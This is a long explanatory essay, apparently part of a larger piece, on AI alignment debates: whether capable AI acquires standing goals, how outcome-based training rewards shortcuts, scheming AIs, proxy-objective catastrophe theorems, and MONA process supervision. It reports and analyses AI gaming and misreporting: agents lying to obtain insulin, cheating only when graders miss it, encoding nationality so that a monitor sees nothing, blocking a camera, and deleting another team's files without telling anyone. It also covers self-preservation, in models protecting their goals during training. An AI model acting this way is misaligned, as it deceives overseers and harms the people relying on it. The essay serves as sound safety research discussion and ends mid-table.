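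Gillen helped write the hard-task argument, so he is not neutral, but Yudkowsky's own words fit Gillen's reading better. In the exchange, Yudkowsky says that "very very little is universally necessary" in AI design, and the essay on MIRI's website explicitly describes practical difficulties, not impossibilities.

Byrnes's reading is understandable, though, because the same essay calls corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". Yudkowsky compares instilling it to getting a system that has mastered arithmetic to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. He expects the training to fail on problems far from those the system was trained on. He therefore seems to think that some preferences about conduct are possible but very hard to instil reliably. That is a weaker claim than the one Byrnes attributed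 to him, even if it leads to similar predictions about the first very capable systems.

### From chess to the Riemann hypothesis

In a later forum discussion, Ngo argued that the hard-task argument proves too much. He took a version about curing cancer and substituted other tasks, ranging from beating a grandmaster at chess, through solving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. Ngo thought the argument clearly fails for chess and guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. Because the steps are the same for every task, some further reason is needed to decide whether the argument works for curing cancer.

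Chess meets all four of Gillen and Barnett's premises to some degree. Checkmate defines success, nobody can foresee everything an opponent will do, and there are far too many positions to store. Strong programs search for moves that lead to good positions, so the argument is right about chess if it concludes only that the program must plan, but wrong if it concludes that the program must have dangerous goals. A chess program doesn't seek out more games in order to win more of them, as *Chess bots do not have goals* observes, and it doesn't set traps for weaker opponents.

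Some participants replied that chess programs are safe because they can consider only legal moves. A system that knew about the wider world might find it easier to drug a grandmaster than to outplay one. Ngo agreed that a highly capable agent with general goals might do such things, but was asking what the *first* system able to do each task would be like. Because evolution shaped people to compete for power much more than to do mathematics, machines might overtake people at mathematics while still being much worse than people at seizing power.

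On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

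A system helped to solve a famous open problem without trying to take over the world, which supports Ngo's guess. Gillen and Barnett include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among their examples of hard tasks, so they can't easily say that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too simple to count.

But the proof is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's claim, because he had made an exception for mathematics. In 2021 he thought it plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not an agent. He expected science to be more dangerous, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to tell them apart. Claude also had human guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude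 with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Gillen and Barnett, by contrast, were describing an AI that does the equivalent of years of human work and directs its own learning.

The safe theorem-prover Yudkowsky imagined was a narrow system that had memorized a vast number of shallow patterns in proofs. Claude is a general-purpose model that can also write software and give advice. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the ability to solve hard problems tends to come with other abilities, though we can't infer such a model's goals from it.

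### From planning to valuing

An agent plans for a result when it works out how to bring it about, and values the result when a preference for it guides what the agent does. The hard-task argument gives strong reason to think that capable systems must plan, but a system can plan for a result that someone else has chosen.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that makes this clearer. They consider agents that can achieve many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* smaller goals. An agent's failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, for example, it succeeds at least half as often. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state. Then anyone who can see how the agent acts when given different goals can recover an estimate of P with an error of at most

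√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.5 and *n* is 101, the error is at most 0.1. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a lot about the effects of its actions, if it can pursue goals with many parts. The proof assumes a finite, fully observable environment with fixed rules. Richens and colleagues show that no such estimate is possible for agents that are competent only at goals about the next step.

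In this theorem, the agent is a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action, so the same agent will pursue something else if it receives a different goal. The goal can require particular actions as well as particular states, as in one example where a robot has to repair a machine by a fixed series of steps. This kind of competence requires knowledge of consequences, but it doesn't require the agent to prefer some consequences to others when nobody has given it a goal.

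*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about two well-known accounts of how AI might seize power, breaks the step from planning to valuing into parts by distinguishing three properties a preference may have. It may be about outcomes. It may extend beyond the *episode* (the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward before updating the system). It may also hold across contexts, so that an AI that wants more diamonds during one task wants them during every other task too.

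| Preference | About outcomes | Reaches beyond the episode | Holds across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win this game of chess | Yes | No | No |
| Get the user to next Thursday's meeting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earn the most reward in the current episode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have more diamonds in the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In one account, an AI behaves well during training to protect a hidden long-term goal. In the other, reward becomes the AI's goal, and it takes control to secure more of it. Both accounts require a preference with all three properties, like the one for diamonds, which is much more than an AI needs to be competent at a task.

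The essay's example is an assistant whose user wants to be on time for a meeting next Thursday. The user asks for help on Monday, and the episode ends that evening. The user has a 70% chance of being on time without help, 90% with a reminder, and 97% with a reminder and a taxi. The assistant sets the reminder and books the taxi. It has chosen its actions for an outcome three days after the episode ends, so it has a preference that reaches beyond the episode. On Tuesday it gets a scientific question to investigate and no longer tries to get the user to the meeting on time.

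Suppose that on Tuesday the assistant reads a news page that mentions a taxi strike on Thursday. An assistant with a standing goal of getting this user to the meeting would have a reason to stop working on the scientific question and rebook. An assistant with only a local goal, which it took up from an instruction and dropped when the task was over, would carry on with the question. Both did equally well on Monday, because Monday's work didn't require the goal to last until Tuesday.

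*Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes the same criticism of Gillen and Barnett in logical terms. It argues that they show, at best, that the AI pursues some outcome in each episode, possibly a different one each time. The takeover stories require a single outcome that the AI pursues in every episode. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother. Gillen and Barnett come closest to the second claim when they suggest that training an AI on ambitious tasks may leave it with ambitious motives. But this is a claim about training, and they also see little initial reason for a trained AI to have completely stable goals.

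Current systems seem to have mostly local goals. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most of them respond to prompts without keeping stable goals from one interaction to the next. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many AI agents can drift from their assigned goals under pressure from material in their context. Developers have reason to fix this, since an agent that forgets its task is not much use. But the fix requires only a goal that lasts until the task is done, not a standing goal.

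### What selects the local goals

The best reply to this is that something constant must decide which local goals an AI takes up. An assistant that helps with meetings and science but refuses to help with a burglary isn't picking its goals at random. When Ngo proposed a system that only writes down plans, Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select them. If the criterion stays the same across tasks and takes later consequences into account, it begins to look like a standing goal about outcomes.

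*Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that there must be such a criterion and that it will often have to extend beyond the episode. But the criterion could be something like "do what the user has asked, within certain standards". An AI that always applied this criterion would pursue different outcomes as the requests changed, rather than one outcome all the time.

Whether this answer works depends on the exact criterion. An assistant whose criterion is to fulfil as many requests as possible has a standing outcome goal, which would give it reasons to stay switched on, attract more users and steer them towards easy requests. An assistant whose criterion is only to fulfil its current request would gain nothing from more users. The two might behave alike for years if they had no chance to influence which requests they receive.

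A commenter on the essay raised harmlessness as a harder case. A harmless AI cares in every context whether its actions will hurt people, including after the episode ends, which seems to be a standing preference about outcomes. The author replied that harmlessness might work as a filter that removes harmful options before the AI compares the rest, without the AI ever representing a harmless world as something to bring about. The commenter thought this made little difference, because an AI that reliably filters out harm still has a preference against a future state.

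The commenter is right that the preference is constant and forward-looking. Whether it acts as a filter or a score doesn't matter much, but it matters more whether it covers only harm the AI causes or all harm. An AI that wants its own actions to cause no harm can satisfy that preference completely by doing nothing, so the preference gives it no reason to gain power. If it instead wants there to be no harm in the world, it has a reason to control anyone who might cause some. The preference to cause no harm oneself is partly about conduct, because an injury counts against a plan only if the agent's own actions caused it.

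Another possible objection is that local goals will not stay local. An assistant that wants its user to be on time on Thursday has a reason on Monday to make sure it will still want this on Wednesday. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that keeping a goal can help achieve it without being the best thing to do all things considered. A sprinter may badly want a gold medal and still not poison the other runners. If the assistant adopted its goal only because it wants to be helpful within certain standards, those standards can also give it a reason to drop the goal.

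That reply depends on the standards existing and being strong enough. Another commenter imagined an AI whose goals depend entirely on context. A typo in a prompt sets one copy to making paperclips, and that copy breaks into other computers and gives many more copies the same prompt. No copy has a standing goal, but together they pursue paperclips for as long as they can keep reproducing the prompt.

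The length of the task also matters. An assistant trying to get someone to a meeting has that goal for only a few days and has little use for power. An AI given ten years to cure cancer would also have a local goal, but for most of that time it would have nearly the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off as an AI with a standing goal. Whether it acted on those reasons would depend on the standards under which it took on the task.

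## What training on outcomes selects for

Whether an AI has such standards, and how strong they are, depends largely on its training. Developers usually first train a language model to imitate a vast amount of human text. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Outcome-based training* scores only the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, and ignores the steps that led to it.

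### How reward changes a policy

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. To improve a policy, the algorithm usually has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains. Reinforcing an attempt makes every step in it more likely, even steps that contributed nothing to its score.

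Suppose the clinic trains its insulin agent on thousands of orders. Honest requests succeed 70% of the time. The agent can also take a shortcut by falsely claiming that patients are in danger, which succeeds 90% of the time. It starts by using each approach half the time, so out of 100 attempts, about 35 honest requests and 45 shortcuts succeed. If training just makes the agent imitate its successes, the shortcut's share rises from 50% to 45/80, or 56%. Each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 9/7, so its share passes 92% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty.

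An agent that began by taking the shortcut in 1% of attempts would take it in 61% after twenty rounds. If it never took the shortcut at first, training wouldn't teach it to, because the algorithm can't reinforce an approach the agent doesn't try. This protection is limited. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training can assemble complex new solutions from simple steps the model already gets right, and an elaborate deception could presumably emerge the same way.

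Training doesn't select against conduct that has no effect on reward. If the agent thanks the supplier in half its messages, and thanks make no difference to the result, then about half of its successes will include thanks, and the habit will stay the same apart from chance fluctuations. Honesty would survive too if honest requests succeeded as often as false ones. Outcome-based training therefore removes conduct that lowers reward, and removes it faster the more reward is lost, but it has no general tendency to remove preferences about conduct.

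Developers can make shortcuts less rewarding by having the grader check for them. If a success earns one point, a detected shortcut loses one, and the grader detects a share *d* of shortcuts, the average reward for a shortcut is 0.9 − *d*. Shortcuts then earn more on average than honest work when *d* is below 20%.

| Policy | Average reward if the grader detects 10% | Average reward if the grader detects 30% |
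|---|---|---|
| Always ask honestly | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always take the shortcut | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Take the shortcut only when the grader would miss it | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Raising detection from 10% to 30% makes always taking the shortcut worse than honesty. But an agent that can tell when the grader would catch it, and takes the shortcut only when it wouldn't, does better than an honest agent at both rates. At 30% detection, it needs to guess correctly only about 63% of the time to beat honesty.

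### The argument from the limit

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes reconstructs the training argument in three steps. Training selects for systems with high reward or low loss (a measure of error). In the limit, the systems that score best are those that explicitly pursue high reward or low loss and care about nothing else. As training methods improve, real systems will get closer to that limit.

In the table, any fixed habit, honest or dishonest, scores less than a policy that works out what each situation will reward. This makes the second step plausible, but the step shows only that no system outscores a perfect reward-seeker, and other systems might tie with it. If the grader detected every shortcut, the reward-seeker would always be honest and would earn 0.70, as would an agent that minds lying, so training could not select between them based on reward. Even in the limit, then, training selects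 only against conduct preferences that sometimes reduce reward, and the number of those depends on how good the grader is. This is only slightly reassuring, because graders will probably make most of their mistakes on new and difficult work, where people most want help.

The third step depends on how much of a system's behaviour comes from reward. Byrnes illustrates this with a model asked for a difficult proof, using numbers he admits are made up. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after the model has learned to imitate text, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. Imitation doubles the chance about 156 times, and reinforcement learning doubles it about eight times. If the real numbers are similar, reinforcement learning mostly selects among patterns that the model learned from people, including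 their scruples.

Byrnes doesn't expect this to last. He thinks training on checkable answers selects for success "by any means necessary", and that superhuman language models would need much more of it. Training for good behaviour might not fix this, because a model that will keep behaving well looks exactly like one that will stop when it gets a chance to seize power, so the training selects for both.

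Evidence from current systems doesn't show steady movement towards the limit. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, CyberScoop reported. The researchers thought this was because of how developers had trained the models. The result is evidence against the idea that greater capability alone leads models to cut corners, but not against the claim that more outcome-based training does.

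Byrnes's main reply is that whether the argument holds depends on the training method. He expects future AI to learn almost entirely by reinforcement, as he believes brains do. He thinks the argument points to "something real and scary" for such systems, but only because developers normally use "behaviorist" rewards, his term for rewards that depend only on external behaviour. Such a reward is the same whether an agent avoids doing bad things or only avoids getting caught, and Byrnes expects the agent to learn the latter, as in the table's bottom row. He thinks a different kind of reward produces compassion and respect for norms in human brains.

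If a reward could penalize the intention to deceive, every shortcut would lose a point whether or not the grader noticed the lie. The shortcut would then earn −0.1 on average, and the agent would gain nothing from selective dishonesty. The training argument therefore doesn't apply to all possible training. But Byrnes calls the science of such rewards underdeveloped, so this is not yet a solution. Any method of reading an agent's intentions would also make mistakes, and strong training might teach the agent to think in ways that the method misses.

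### Reward need not become the goal

A more basic objection, from Turner, is that a network need not adopt reward as its goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. It would run past a coin placed in the middle.

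The coin agent was rewarded only for a result but learned something closer to a habit of conduct. Seeking reward, seeking coins and running to the right all earned the same score in training, so something other than reward must have determined which one it learned. According to the training argument, such habits fail when tasks vary enough. Moving the coin around during training would have removed the habit of running right, and varying the object that earns reward might have removed the desire for coins. A policy of finding out what the grader rewards would have survived both changes.

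*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper behind the coin discussion, calls reward-seeking a "natural attractor" because tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function, so a model might develop a general drive to do it. A model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that it seemed to differ from what the users or developers wanted. They then measured how often each model did what the grader seemed to reward and how often it did what the users or developers wanted.

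The team applied the test to OpenAI's o3 at four stages of its training, all before any safety training. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff did much of the work, reports that reinforcement learning of the kind developers use in production increased reward-seeking. In a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to cheat, the test measured an average shift of 86% towards the grader's preference, compared with 33% for the same model without that training.

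This is good evidence against the view that reward leaves behind only habits like running to the right, because at least some models learn about the grader and adjust to it. It is weaker evidence for the training argument's conclusion. A model may follow the grader because it wants high scores for their own sake, because scores serve some further aim, or because it treats the grader's preferences as a clue to what its task is. And a shift of 86% in a model trained to cheat falls far short of showing that the model cares only about reward.

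### How far ahead training reaches

An agent that wants reward may want it only until its task ends. The length of the episode limits how far ahead training can push an agent to look, and Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit developers choose to call one, such as a game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period over which training punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to the start of July, no update can depend on anything that happens after that, so the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, though it may be far shorter.

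Carlsmith uses a game to show how the two can differ. Each day, an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, giving always leaves today's agent a point worse off, even though everyone would be better off if all of them gave. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, agents trained with policy gradients, a standard method, learned to take the point. Another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time, although the method was supposed to ignore later episodes.

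Q-learning can cause this because it estimates the value of each action from the rewards that accompany it. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly gives on days after it has given, so it credits giving with the 10 points it receives on those days. Carlsmith also describes selection between whole agents. If developers let 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favour any agent that can sacrifice earlier games to do better in that one. An agent may therefore have reason to look beyond the unit that developers call an episode. Some developers deliberately shorten the incentivized episode, as in Google DeepMind's MONA method.

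Training doesn't directly push a model to care about anything after the incentivized episode. Carlsmith's example is a model that earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that wants coins within ten minutes and one that wants coins for all time may earn the same reward. But suppose the model can collect 100 coins, or collect 60 and use the remaining time to build a machine that will make 1,000 coins tomorrow. The model that wants coins for all time builds the machine and earns less reward, so training weakens its goal. If no such choice comes up in training, that goal can survive because it doesn't reduce reward, and honesty can survive under the same condition.

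Carlsmith suggests several ways such a goal could arise. Training might favour a goal without a time limit because it is simpler, and a simpler goal might even earn more reward by leaving more of the network free for finding coins. Training is also imperfect enough to leave in place some goals that slightly reduce reward. Evolution may be a precedent, since it can't have selected people for caring about what happens in a trillion years, yet some people do care.

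A model with a long-range goal might also understand that it is in training and collect all 100 coins to stop training from changing its goal. This would make the goal hard to remove once the model had it, but doesn't explain how the model acquired it. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. A model must be able to do this to protect a goal, but it may do so without trying to protect anything.

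Longer tasks could make such goals more likely. Carlsmith notes that if an episode lasts a month, a model that wants reward has a reason to help seize control of the grading process if doing so would increase its reward within the month, even if it has no goals beyond the episode. Training on such episodes might also teach a model more about long-term consequences and make it used to thinking about them, which would make it easier for a longer-range goal to develop. Carlsmith also has an intuition that a model trained to look a month ahead is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to look five minutes ahead, but he admits that he can't justify it. The direct argument against expecting such goals applies equally to long and short episodes, since training can't punish a model for neglecting what happens trillions of years from now.

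The other route is to create a long-range goal on purpose. A company that wants an AI to maximize its profit over a year can't wait a year for each training update, so its staff might reward actions they expect to be profitable. If their judgement is good and hard to manipulate, the model may do best by actually caring about profit. Otherwise it may learn to please the people judging it. Carlsmith adds that judging actions early makes it harder to control which long-range goal develops. Staff might correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm to many other people that a grader who could wait three years would see.

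So an AI could have goals that extend well beyond the episode, but this needs a further cause, such as simplicity, imperfect training or a deliberate choice by developers. Deliberate choice seems the least speculative of these, because companies have obvious commercial reasons to want AI that pursues long-range results.

### What follows if an agent does maximize a fixed outcome objective

The training argument matters most if pursuing a slightly wrong objective is dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that it is under certain conditions. They call an objective consequentialist if it evaluates outcomes, and deontological if it evaluates actions directly, as when developers train a model to imitate what people do. In their model, an outcome can be everything the agent will ever observe, not just how things end up, so a consequentialist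 objective can include some preferences about what happens along the way, as long as those events show up in the agent's observations.

In the model, a designer has a true reward function, *r*\*, which gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. It is too complicated to write down, so the agent receives a proxy, *r̂*, which is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could rule out both tricks, but not every trick a sufficiently capable agent might find.

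In their model, Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, *V*₀, is the best expected value from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot following such a policy would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second, *V̄*, is the best expected true value from perfectly optimizing a reward function that contains none of this information. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary function, so they take *V̄* to be near zero and well below *V*₀. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† between the two.

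The main theorem says how much information about *r*\* the proxy must contain to keep the agent's expected value at or above that threshold:

I(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + *σ̄*/2).

Here I is mutual information, and *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true value that results from optimizing the uninformed function. The number *p* measures how attainable single outcomes are. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Then *p* is the largest of these averages. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

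D(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

To see where 1/*p* comes from, imagine 1,000 boxes, each full of possible outcomes. The environment will open one box, and the agent will take the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. The designer doesn't know which box will open, so the proxy must rank a good outcome first in most of them. If knowing the values in one box doesn't help predict the values in another, the designer has to supply separate information for each box, and D is roughly the amount needed per box.

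The bound can range from modest to enormous. If the threshold is 0.5 and *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures for the coding agent. They suppose that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a full contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. It reaches terabytes only if good outcomes are rarer than one in a number with trillions of digits. They could be that rare if most possible sequences of observations are noise, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

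The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped so that those in the same group have equal value. The result then depends on whether the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that grouping may not help, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together.

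The size of the multiplier 1/*p* depends heavily on that claim. If a group has 1,000 outcomes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, and they are all attainable or all unattainable together, the multiplier stays at 1,000. If their chances are independent, at least one is attainable 63% of the time, and the multiplier falls to about 1.6. A broad group such as "the grid works and nobody gets hurt" probably contains something attainable in nearly every environment.

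The last assumption is that the designer's values are independent of which results the agent can bring about. This too is doubtful, since people form many of their values by living in the world the agent will act in. The theorem describes precisely how a fixed objective can fail, but it doesn't show that any particular objective will.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalize the agent for departing from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and a number λ sets how strongly it optimizes the proxy. The best agent under this penalty picks each policy with probability proportional to *e* raised to λ times that policy's expected proxy reward.

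For example, take 10,000 policies that look equally good beforehand. Useless policies make up 5,000 of them, with a true value and proxy reward of 0, and 4,999 are helpful, with a true value and proxy reward of 1. The last one exploits a flaw in the proxy, so its proxy reward is 2 but its true value is −1. An agent that picks at random achieves an average true value of 0.50. When λ is 3, the average rises to 0.95 because the agent rarely picks the useless policies or the one that exploits the flaw. When λ is 10, it picks the exploiting policy most of the time, and the average falls to −0.63.

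The theorem guarantees that some proxy and some value of λ do better than *V*₀, however little information the designer can supply. It requires only that policies that look equally good beforehand sometimes turn out not to be. It doesn't specify which λ to choose or how large the gain will be. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a model close to its earlier version or by stopping training early.

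Strong optimization of a bad proxy doesn't always produce a dangerous agent. Byrnes imagines an opponent pointing out that a language model trained too hard against a learned reward may just print "bean" over and over. He replies that today's reinforcement learning is too weak to build a competent agent by itself, and that a stronger method would produce one that pursues strange goals intelligently. This agrees with Marklund and colleagues, who describe catastrophes that result from an agent's competence. Byrnes's reply also implies that today's harmless failures are poor evidence about what stronger methods would do.

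These theorems assume an agent that already optimizes the proxy, fully or within a limit, so they don't show which goals training produces. The coin agent, by contrast, was rewarded for a result but never came to aim at it. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so the released model isn't explicitly optimizing the objective. They leave open whether it might behave as though it were. These results therefore describe what could go wrong if the training argument is right, and can't be used to support it.

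### What cheating rates can reveal

Measuring how often models take shortcuts is a more direct way to study what training has produced. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

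Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the uncertainty range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

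The spread in cheating rates is far too wide to be chance. All of these models come from companies that use reinforcement learning heavily, so outcome-based training alone evidently doesn't determine how often a model cheats. The rates are useful to anyone choosing an agent, but we can't infer a model's final goals from them. A model that cares about honesty and one that expects the grader to catch cheating would both score near zero. A model with a high rate may cheat because it wants reward, wants to finish the task, or has picked up a bad habit.

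The same model also cheats at different rates in different circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and had seen no one else's work, 33% cheated. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents were more plausibly taking cues about what counts as acceptable than gaining a new final goal from seeing a neighbour's work. Such cues can matter both to an agent that wants reward and to one that wants to do its job properly.

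Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that simple changes to make cheating harder reduced the cheating rate by 87.7%, or 5.7 percentage points, without reducing task success. But models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Difficulty changes the insulin agent's incentives in the same way. With detection at 30%, the shortcut earns 0.60 and honesty earns 0.70. If the orders become harder and honest requests succeed only 40% of the time, the shortcut again earns more.

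## What training on process selects for, and what it costs

Developers can also use *process-based training*, which rewards each step an agent takes based on whether an overseer approves of it, without waiting for its real-world result. For example, an overseer who read the insulin agent's message before it was sent could give it a low score for the lie, no matter how many vials the lie would have obtained.

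*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* made an early case for this in 2022. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote it at Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. They wanted systems made of small tasks that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning in each task. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, a system that advises on iron supplements could search for studies, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest, and a person could check each stage.

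People use "process-based" to mean three different things: that a person can follow the steps, that each step earns its own reward, or that training stops rewards for later results from flowing back to the steps that led to them. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), Byrnes says he needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, meant by it. Karnofsky's version would let an AI think in private for five hours before proposing an email. It requires only that the AI has no contact with the outside world in that time, and that nothing the email later causes affects the training.

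| Method | Readable steps | A reward for each step | No reward flows back from later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with step rewards | Not required | Yes | No |
| Karnofsky's version | Not required | Yes | Yes |

Readable steps guarantee little by themselves. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) notes that even when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, nobody can verify that the answer depended on that reasoning. Whether training rewards a step for its later results matters more here, because an agent rewarded that way can learn to plan for those results.

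### How MONA works

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent in state *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximizes

*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps and γ is the discount rate. A MONA agent learns to maximize only

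*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take steps that help much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward" in a post about the work, as opposed to the foresight that ordinary training produces by adding up future rewards.

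Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then the program itself. The overseer checks only that the tests are correct, so thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.9. The agent's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards together, so it favours trivial tests, which earn a total of 1.9, over thorough ones, which earn 1.5. MONA rewards the choice of tests separately, so both kinds earn 0.9 and an agent that already writes thorough tests has no incentive to stop. Outcome-based training doesn't select for or against conduct that doesn't affect reward, and MONA puts much more conduct in that category.

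Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that fits into a single step, such as writing a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. Developers therefore have to make steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately.

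### What the experiments found

DeepMind's team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards were used to reinforce earlier actions. In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then a program, much as in the example. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had kept back.

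In the second setting, the agent had to summarize each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, whereas cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that. The ordinary agent scored nearly perfectly, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively if the applicant was English than if the applicant was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

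At one point the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. The ordinary agent still left nationality out, probably because the model already tended not to mention it. The step reward therefore contributed less to the agent's apparent good conduct than it might have seemed.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes its results for ordinary training and for MONA with ideal approval from data that DeepMind released, and adds a small experiment in which a trained classifier gives the approval.

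| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
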